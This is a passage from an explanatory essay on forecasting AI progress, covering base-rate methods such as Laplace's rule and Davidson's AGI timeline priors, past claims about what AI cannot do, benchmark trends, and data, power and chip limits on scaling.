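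The forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a test of the original rule (Sempere 2023, *Measure is unceasing*). He took 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, left out those with too little written about them to trace, and used only the age of each to predict how many of them would be solved. Since all 206 were open when he chose them, he couldn't have favoured conjectures that were later solved.

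His predictions are much higher than the rates fitted to past conjectures would suggest. The table applies all three to his 206 cases.

| Basis of the prediction | Solved within 3 years | Solved within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule (90% range) | 6 to 16 | 23 to 40 |
| 1% a year, as Hisano and Sornette found | About 6 | About 20 |
| Half-life of 117 years, as Bergal found | About 4 | About 12 |

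The three-year check, which fell due around the start of 2026, can't distinguish these well, because a count of six or seven would be unsurprising under any of them. The ten-year check should at least distinguish Laplace's rule from the half-life of 117 years. But the 206 conjectures aren't independent tests, because a new technique or a better computer program could solve many of them at once. The rule would then fail for a reason that has little to do with the conjectures' ages. Sempere planned to become more sceptical of the rule if the count fell outside its 99 per cent range, and then to see whether adding more imaginary failures would fix it.

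### Davidson's yearly chance of success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) adapted Laplace's rule to forecast AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He set aside everything known about how AI systems work and asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build AGI without success.

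AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years. Laplace's rule then gives a 20 per cent chance of success by the end of 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. Those chances are far too high for a very ambitious project, and a forecast that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 yearly failures.

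Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50 per cent with a smaller chance, 1/N, which he called the first-trial probability. In the version he prefers, the chance of success in the next year, after n years of failure, is

1 / (N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next t years is t / (N + n + t − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 300 means giving the project an even chance of success within its first 299 years. The chance of AGI between 2020 and the end of 2036 is then 16/379, or about 4 per cent.

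Under the formula, how much the years of failure should count also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began with Laplace's yearly chance of 1 in 2 would have lowered it to 1 in 66 by 2020. If they had begun with 1 in 300, they would have lowered it only to 1 in 364, because 64 years of failure are no surprise in a project that was likely to take centuries. Decades without success are therefore weak evidence that AGI is out of reach, unless we had expected it to be fairly easy.

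To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The last column shows what each would imply if it were the only one.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the least, 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | 0.5%, 4% or 12% |
| Inventions that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
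| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 9%, or below 4% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson thought the conjectures, which AI Impacts had collected, had the best data of the four classes but were the least relevant to AGI. He considered the first class the most relevant, and supported it with 11 achievements in fields such as physics, medicine and transport, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the median leaves out projects that failed or are still running, as the 51-year average did in the invented example. Davidson noticed this and tried to allow for it in his conservative estimate, but without data on those projects he had to guess how large the allowance should be.

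He settled on a first-trial probability of about 1/300 and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. He also tried defining trials by units of effort instead of calendar years. If each 1 per cent increase in total AI research counts as a trial, a fast-growing field has more trials per year, and his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent. If trials are instead defined by increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate rises to 15 per cent. His final estimate, which combined these versions and included some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8 per cent, with plausible assumptions giving anything from 1 to 18 per cent.

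### Choosing a start date and a reference class

The main objection to all these methods is that the answer depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting and which past cases they count. In early 1960, Kolmogorov could have counted 4,000 years in which people had multiplied without finding a faster method. Laplace's rule would then have given about a 1 in 4,000 chance of someone finding one in the next year. If he had counted only from 1956, the year NTNU (2019) gives for the conjecture, the chance would have been 1 in 6. The later start seems better, because few people had any reason to count the steps in a multiplication before computers existed, but this is easier to see now than it was before Karatsuba's discovery.

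Davidson tested several start dates for efforts to build AGI. One was about 2000, by which time computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable. Another was around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. A third was 5000 BC, because people have arguably been trying to automate their work since then.

| Start date | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
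|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Davidson replied that in the last row, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 was then between 4 and 5 per cent, about half the figure for a 1956 start.

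The table also shows that moving the start date between 1956 and 2000 hardly changes the forecast if the first-trial probability is low. Davidson explains that the years of failure then have little influence, so it matters less how many there were. But the forecast then depends mostly on the first-trial probability that the forecaster chose. Davidson based that choice on the reference class, and even within the class he trusted most, his figures ranged from 1/3000 to 1/50.

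A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, called the method "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI and so no sensible probability to give it. Davidson argued that the method is a reasonable way to spread one's uncertainty over many years, and that the results depend mainly on the inputs. He did not claim that AI research consists of separate attempts with the same chance of success.

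He also accepted that his method ignores how close existing systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving, which some people consider the most important evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the five years from 2021 to 2025 count only as five more failures, which lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. The drop would be the same regardless of how much AI systems improved in those years.

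## What AI was said to be unable to do

Sceptics have not only doubted that AGI is near but also made many narrower claims about what AI can't do, which anyone can check one at a time. If these claims fail more often or sooner than claimed limits in other fields, forecasters should give new claims about AI's limits less weight.

### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple patterns. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake.

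In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for some patterns no choice of weights will work. The simplest is "exclusive or", where the perceptron should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to meet three conditions:

- a > t and b > t, so that either input alone switches it on
- 0 ≤ t, so that it stays off when both inputs are off
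- a + b ≤ t, so that it stays off when both inputs are on

The first condition implies that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the last condition.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit switches on when at least one input is on, and another only when both are. A final unit switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew before 1969 that extra layers could do this, but they had no good way to find the weights for a large network. If a unit can only be on or off, a small change in a weight usually leaves its output the same, so researchers couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could learn if each unit's output changed smoothly with its input. Their method,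 backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributes to the error and adjusts all the layers together.

Minsky and Papert proved a theorem about single-layer networks that still holds, although multilayer training bypassed it. They also gave their "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would prove "sterile", but thought researchers should check this. That guess was wrong, and a reader who gave it as much weight as the theorem would have expected neural networks to fail altogether.

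### Dreyfus and the optimists

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research with alchemy in a paper for the RAND Corporation. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged much of his criticism remarkably accurate. Dreyfus expected the optimism of the time to fade and saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. He also described a cycle in which early successes led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

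But Dreyfus also said that "the boundary may be near" and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers. By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most texts understandably. Dreyfus had been right about the methods of his day but had not expected researchers to find better ones. He later said he had never called AI impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues chose to judge him by what he wrote in 1965.

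The leading experts of the time made the opposite mistake. In 1955 the organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and the organisers as well qualified as anyone alive. A neutral observer would have mistakenly trusted them over an outsider like Dreyfus.

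Optimists kept making such mistakes. Of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates varied as widely as non-experts'.

A better test is a complete list of predictions published before the outcomes were known. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of predictions about computers, many of them for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order. The volunteers rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. In a review that Kurzweil himself commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108. By the volunteers' ratings, about half of these bold claims about what computers would soon do were wrong, so doubting a claimed limit is no reason to expect someone to break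 it soon.

Some well-known arguments against AI don't belong in either count. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. Searle concluded that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. His argument puts no limit on what AI can do, so no AI achievement could disprove it.

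### Marcus's ten limits

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, "may well be approaching a wall". His paper *Deep Learning* (Marcus 2018) listed ten weaknesses. He qualified nine of them with "thus far", so they describe the systems of 2018, and later systems can't refute them. These nine count as claimed limits only because he also argued that deep learning would need other techniques to overcome them.

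The table gives an example of each weakness from his paper and a rough verdict for October 2026.

| Weakness | Marcus's example | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Learning a made-up word from one definition | Example solved, but training takes far more text than anyone could read |
| Copes badly with new situations | Answering a question after someone adds a misleading sentence | Improved, but some models still fail when a problem changes form |
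| Can't represent nested structure well | A sentence with another sentence inside it | Example solved |
| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Who leaves whom in "John promised to leave Mary" | Example solved |
| Is not transparent | Finding out why a network made a decision | Still largely true |
| Makes poor use of background knowledge | Whether a polyester shirt can go in a salad | Example solved |
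| Can't tell causes from correlations | Taller children know more words, but not because they are taller | Example solved, though experts dispute how general the ability is |
| Assumes a stable world | Google's flu forecasts, which missed the peak of the 2013 season | Unresolved |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Altered images that fool a network | Still true |
| Is hard to engineer with | Guaranteeing that a system will work in new conditions | Still true |

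Current language models can handle Marcus's examples for five of the ten weaknesses he listed in 2018. If that is enough for a limit to count as broken, half the limits on his list were broken in less than nine years. If the general weakness must be gone, at least two of the five don't count, and other readers would score some rows differently. Even three out of ten is a high rate compared with open mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year. Only 8 per cent of them would have been solved in that time. But Marcus chose weaknesses that many researchers were already trying to fix, so his list doesn't represent everything that AI could not do in 2018.

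Most of the evidence that models still fail when a problem changes form comes from smaller systems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) gave models mathematics problems with rearranged text and a rule for restoring it. On one kind of rearrangement, a small open model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and got every answer wrong.

Marcus thought many of the ten weaknesses came from a single fault, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, but used only even ones. The networks learned to repeat most even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, they returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training had never required a 1 as the last digit. Marcus concluded that networks can fill gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them.

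A recent experiment suggests that a neural network's ability to solve puzzles larger than those it trained on depends on how much larger they are. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a variant of Sudoku with snowflake-shaped boards. After training on boards of up to 36 squares, the network solved 99 per cent of puzzles one size larger. On boards of 60 squares, it solved half and gave wrong answers to another 31 per cent. When the researchers included larger boards in the training, it solved 99 per cent of puzzles on boards up to two sizes larger than any it had trained on.

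Davis and colleagues' system also supports Marcus's advice to combine deep learning with other techniques. The network crosses out digits it rates as unlikely, and when several possibilities remain, a search procedure picks one and continues from there. In the test with larger training boards, the network solved only 79 per cent of the puzzles in one pass without the search.

But Marcus underestimated one method that his paper discussed. Some researchers had suggested training networks on unlabelled video by making them predict the next frame. He thought this useful but doubted that it would solve the problems on his list. Modern language models learn mainly in the same way, by predicting the next word, and this training helped to solve several of his examples. Kyle Stanford's idea of unconceived alternatives can't explain this mistake, because Marcus had considered the method and judged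 it too weak. Developers have since added other kinds of training and given models tools such as calculators and search engines, so he could still argue that deep learning needed help.

### Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set himself a stricter test on 1 January 2018, when he published a table of dated predictions and promised to review them every year. They covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel (Brooks, 2025, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*). He predicted that many events would not happen before a specific year. Each of these predictions is a claimed limit with a stated end date, which avoids later disputes about how long the limit was supposed to last.

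Brooks grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but has been more willing to discuss his mistakes. His 2026 review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, includes a section on developments he failed to foresee eight years earlier.

Brooks retired the tables in mid-2026, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few of the dates were still to come and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. Even a list written in advance can go out of date, and predictions about events that nobody is still working towards count as unresolved.

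He has replaced the tables with five broader predictions for the years to 2036. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he predicts that Waymo and Zoox will be the only self-driving car companies that matter in the United States, and that the key measure will be how often people have to intervene, which will be harder to score than a date.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple described an apparent limit on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested these models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

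One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. In another, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping the positions of red and blue checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

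Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which this happened, the reasoning models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

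The number of moves a puzzle required didn't fully explain which ones the models failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

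Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple's test had failed models for not solving impossible puzzles. He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model would write out. Some models described the pattern and then stopped, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. When he asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, nearly all the answers were correct. Such programs usually solve the puzzle by calling themselves on a smaller stack, the kind of nested structure Marcus thought deep learning handled badly.

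Lawsen admitted that he had run too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. He also credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. Their main finding did not depend on either, because models had already failed with three pairs and most had collapsed before nine disks. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. The first wrong move typically came at about move 40, so running out of tokens can't have caused the error.

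The researchers did not accept a program as an answer, because the models had probably seen standard programs for these puzzles during training. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out a long procedure itself, whereas Lawsen had tested whether it knew the procedure. A correct program is enough for someone who just needs the moves. But a model that can't follow a procedure for 255 steps may also make mistakes in long tasks for which nobody has written a program.

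### What a sudden collapse means

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing L moves without a mistake is p^L. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
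| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each disk doubles the number of moves, so a model with a steady error rate also collapses within a few disks. If it made a tenth as many errors, it could handle about three more disks with the same chance of success. A collapse like this shows how reliable the model is today but does not establish a limit for later models.

But a steady error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. Near-perfect scores with five disks suggest that Claude got about 99.9 per cent of moves right, which would give it a 77 per cent chance of solving the puzzle with eight, yet it hardly ever did. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, which supports Shojaee and colleagues against the explanation that small mistakes add up.

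Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the test to nine puzzles and included newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Performance again dropped sharply, often by more than 50 per cent, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They took the sudden drops as a sign that models rely on rules of thumb, since real reasoning, they argued, should get worse gradually. The table shows why sudden drops don't imply this when the number of steps grows exponentially, and their paper contains the formula behind it. Their finding that being better at one kind of puzzle did not make a model better at others is better evidence for their view.

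Newer models have since made progress on two other kinds of puzzle. In April 2026 Davis and colleagues gave three leading models 200 very hard Sudokus and 200 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, in which the model had to find a shortest path. None of the models solved any of them. In October they gave newer models 50 of each.

| Models | Sudokus solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 (April) | 0% | 0% |
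| GPT-6.1 Sol (October) | 44% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October) | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 68% | 26% |

Models scored above zero within six months, so the zeros were not a ceiling. Better models may not fully explain the improvement. In October the models wrote an average of about 19,000 to 51,000 tokens per Sudoku, and Davis and colleagues don't give the output limit for April. If it was much lower, the April models might have failed partly because they reached it. Even in October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit of 100,000 tokens on 14 of the 50 Sudokus.

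The results also depend on what counts as AI. Davis and colleagues' network is about a thousandth the size of even a small language model, and it solved 99.999 per cent of 422,786 Sudokus of the same kind. A small language model they trained on 1,000 of these puzzles solved none of the 256 in its final test. The claim that AI can't solve very hard Sudokus was therefore never true of systems built for the purpose, and was true of general language models for only a short time.

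### Why benchmarks fall so quickly

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Scores on some of the hardest benchmarks have risen from near zero to above 90 per cent in about 14 months. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The best AI score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest part rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026.

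Epoch corrected the FrontierMath problems between those two dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The early score may have been too low, because a system that solved a problem correctly would get no credit if the official answer was wrong. But corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

Fourteen months is much shorter than the 61 years between Scherzer's theorem and a better electron microscope. But a low score on a new benchmark is a claimed limit only if somebody says that AI can't raise it. Benchmarks are also a biased sample of the things AI can't do. Their designers need to know the right answers, so they normally choose problems that people have already solved. They also look for problems on which current systems do badly, so scores start low and have room to rise. Once scores are high, researchers move on to a new benchmark.

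Suppose there are 100 tasks that no AI system can do today. People can do 40 of them, and nobody has ever done the other 60. Two years later, AI systems can do 36 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. A benchmark drawn only from the tasks people can do would show a success rate of 90 per cent, but the rate for all 100 tasks would be 39 per cent. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one measures how often "AI can't do this" has turned out to be wrong.

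Limits on reliability may last longest, and a high average score can hide them. In the October mazes, the models' most common mistake was finding a longer path than necessary. The next most common was drawing the grid wrongly, usually by giving a row 29 characters instead of 30. Language models also still make false claims with confidence. An error rate that is tolerable in a short answer can ruin a task with hundreds of steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

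Neural networks can be far more reliable in a narrow task, especially if they are allowed to give no answer. Davis and colleagues' Sudoku network gave a wrong answer only 4 times in 1.27 million attempts. But the researchers could only measure this reliability, not prove it in advance, which is close to what Marcus meant when he called deep learning hard to engineer with.

### Problems that nobody has solved

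Open mathematical problems avoid one of the biases of benchmarks, because nobody knows the answers when the test begins. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra, given a fixed budget, had solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems, or about 3 per cent.

The published result includes the 66 failures, so readers can calculate a success rate, which they couldn't do from a news story about a single proof. That rate applies only to one model and one budget. A newer model, or the same model with a larger budget, might solve more. Some of the remaining problems may also be impossible for any human or AI to solve.

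The same model solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems and scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath in the same month, which shows how much the choice of problems matters. Yet 2 out of 68 is not low for mathematics. At the rates found by Bergal and by Hisano and Sornette for well-known conjectures, people would solve fewer than one of 68 open problems in an average year. The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because many of Erdős's problems have had much less attention than famous conjectures and may be easier.

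## Limits on data, power and computing in AI forecasts

AI developers need text to train their models on, chips to do the calculations and electricity to run the chips. Forecasters have predicted that each could run short around the end of the decade. Even if developers get past such a shortage, it may delay them or raise their costs.

### Cap, delay and cost

A limit can cap progress, delay it or raise its cost. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) reported that the computing power used to train the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. Suppose this growth continues and a limit takes effect in 2028. The table shows how much useful computing power developers would then have for their largest model, as a multiple of the 2028 amount.

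| Effect of the limit | 2031 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 1,024 |
| Doubles the cost | 32 | 512 |
| Delays growth by three years | 1 | 16 |
| Caps growth | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the cost sets developers back by only six months at fourfold yearly growth. A permanent cap and a three-year delay look the same in 2031, although developers eventually get past the limit that causes the delay. A limit that breaks after ten years holds for the whole period of a five-year forecast. Forecasters therefore need to know how many limits of a given kind broke within a few years, and the share that eventually broke can be misleading.

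### A slow class and a fast class

Suppose a forecaster in 2028 wants to know how likely developers are to bypass the limit by 2031. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of a bypass within t years is

1 − e^(−ht)

For a limit that resembles old scientific limits, she might use a bypass rate of 0.0064 a year, which gives a 2 per cent chance of a bypass within three years. That is the rate in the invented set of ten limits, and it is close to the rate at which mathematicians settle famous conjectures. If the limit is more like those in fast-moving engineering, she might use 0.35 a year, which gives a half-life of two years and a 65 per cent chance of a bypass within three years. The 0.35 is an assumption, though chipmakers did get past the floor for a single exposure within a few years of approaching it.

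If she isn't sure which class the limit belongs to, she can average the two answers.

| Weight on the fast class | Chance of a bypass within three years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 52% |
| 100% | 65% |

Suppose she chooses an even split, and three years pass without a bypass. A limit from the slow class had a 98 per cent chance of lasting that long, and one from the fast class had a 35 per cent chance. Her weight on the fast class should then fall to

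(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.26

Her estimate for the following three years falls from 33 to about 18 per cent. Three years of evidence therefore change her forecast by about 15 percentage points, while the choice of class could have changed it by 63 points.

She also has to decide when to start counting. If developers foresaw the limit in 2022 and began working on a bypass then, the fast rate implies an 88 per cent chance that they will have one ready by 2028, before the limit binds. Developers had about that much warning of a shortage of human-written text.

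### The supply of human-written text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the amount of text developers were using with the amount that existed. The largest training sets held about 2 trillion words and were doubling every 16 months. The researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text, including books, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and carefully filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words, growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year. At those rates, the largest training sets would catch up with the stock in about three years.

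The researchers concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026 and that lower-quality text would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. They thought AI progress might slow as a result, unless developers found new sources or learned to do more with the same data. They said text written by AI could make the supply practically endless, but they weren't sure how useful it would be.

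In 2024 they revised the forecast to say that developers would use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. By then, the largest training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The text would run out a year or two earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of it, which they do because small models are cheaper to run. According to Fortune (2024), the researchers moved the date because developers had learned to make better use of the text they had, for instance by training on it several times.

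Villalobos and colleagues also considered private text, such as social media posts and instant messages. Adding it could bring the stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half because training sets were growing so quickly. Using private messages would also seriously violate people's privacy, and the messages are held by several competing companies.

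### What developers did instead

One response was to generate text with AI models. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt the same problem many times while a program checks the answers and keeps the correct ones. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Developers can then train the next model on solutions that the current one rarely finds.

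Using a checker to filter generated answers works less well when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 10 out of 100 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. It then keeps 10 correct answers and, on average, 4.5 wrong ones, so almost a third of the new training data is wrong. Epoch AI expected that with imperfect checkers, the quality of generated data might stop improving however much computing developers used.

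Another method is to have a model rewrite human text in new forms. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 1.4 million tokens per article. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator trained with rewards for staying faithful to the human source and for producing text that the model being trained can still learn from. Both methods stretch the supply of human text but still need it, since the models that do the rewriting learned from human text too.

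Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check the answers, but much less new text. The model tries a problem repeatedly, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, concluded that human text might run out by 2030 but that training data would not, partly because developers can use computing power to generate more of it in this way.

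Developers can also improve a reasoning model's answers without more training by letting it write for longer. But they pay for training only once, and for this extra computing every time someone asks a question.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much extra computing developers would need to replace human text with text generated by models. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times as much computing as its best existing one. Earlier work suggested that the existing model could match the new model's answers by reasoning step by step, using ten times as much computing per answer. Generating enough of these answers would take about as much computing as training the new model on them, so the total would double. Epoch AI called this very speculative, because nobody had yet shown that the method worked for the main training of a leading model. If the method does work, the shortage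 of text would delay developers rather than stop them, by about six months judging by the first table.

According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in, because "somehow that seems inefficient".

### Refuted, bypassed or postponed

The stock of human text is still finite, so nobody has refuted the limit itself. But the slowdown feared in 2022 had not come by late 2026, and that practical prediction has failed so far. It is harder to tell whether developers bypassed the shortage or only postponed it, because they seldom publish what they train on. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that AI companies had already used up all human-made data (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). If he was right, the text ran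 out roughly when first forecast, and developers bypassed the limit. Otherwise, they may have postponed it by filtering text better and reusing it.

The 2024 forecast is unresolved, since its middle estimate is still two years away. The largest training run whose size is publicly known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is a hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which human text would run out under the forecast. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, developers would reach that amount in just under three years. But the forecast is based on the assumption that they would use this computing to train on human text. If they use much of it for reinforcement learning and generated data, they could reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with human text left over.

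Some researchers still expect the shortage to slow AI. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) argues that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models may amplify those models' errors and produce less varied output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats generated data as the answer to the shortage but also covers its risks. It notes that formulas for predicting a model's performance now include the share of generated text in its training data. The evidence that generated data can replace human text is strongest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. It is much weaker in subjects such as history or law, where no program can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

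### Power and chips

Text was one of four possible constraints in Epoch AI's 2024 study. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. For each constraint, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that would be possible by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest possible training run by 2030, in FLOP |
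|---|---|
| Electricity, from several data centres together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays within the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue until 2030 and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. It based its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts in total. A training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computing. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama 3.1 used, or 6 gigawatts. The largest power station in the United States has a capacity of 6.8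 gigawatts.

Epoch AI later projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, 2 million chips and $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Even so, *AI in 2030* found no single strong reason for the trend to stop before 2030. It listed nervous investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown.

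Electricity is more likely to delay progress than to cap it. In 2024 Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the equipment to power the chips would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips themselves. Even if all of that were an added cost, it would set a developer back only about three months at fourfold yearly growth. But arranging enough new gas or solar power would take three to five years, and developers couldn't avoid most of that wait by spending more.

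Larger data centres also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes xAI's first Colossus data centre, built in 122 days, as an exception, since similar projects usually take one to two years. Meta expected its much larger Hyperion site to take four to five years. To increase computing power fourfold a year, developers need a data centre ten times larger every 20 months. If each tenfold step took three years, and developers waited for the results of one before starting the next, growth would fall to about 2.2-fold a year.

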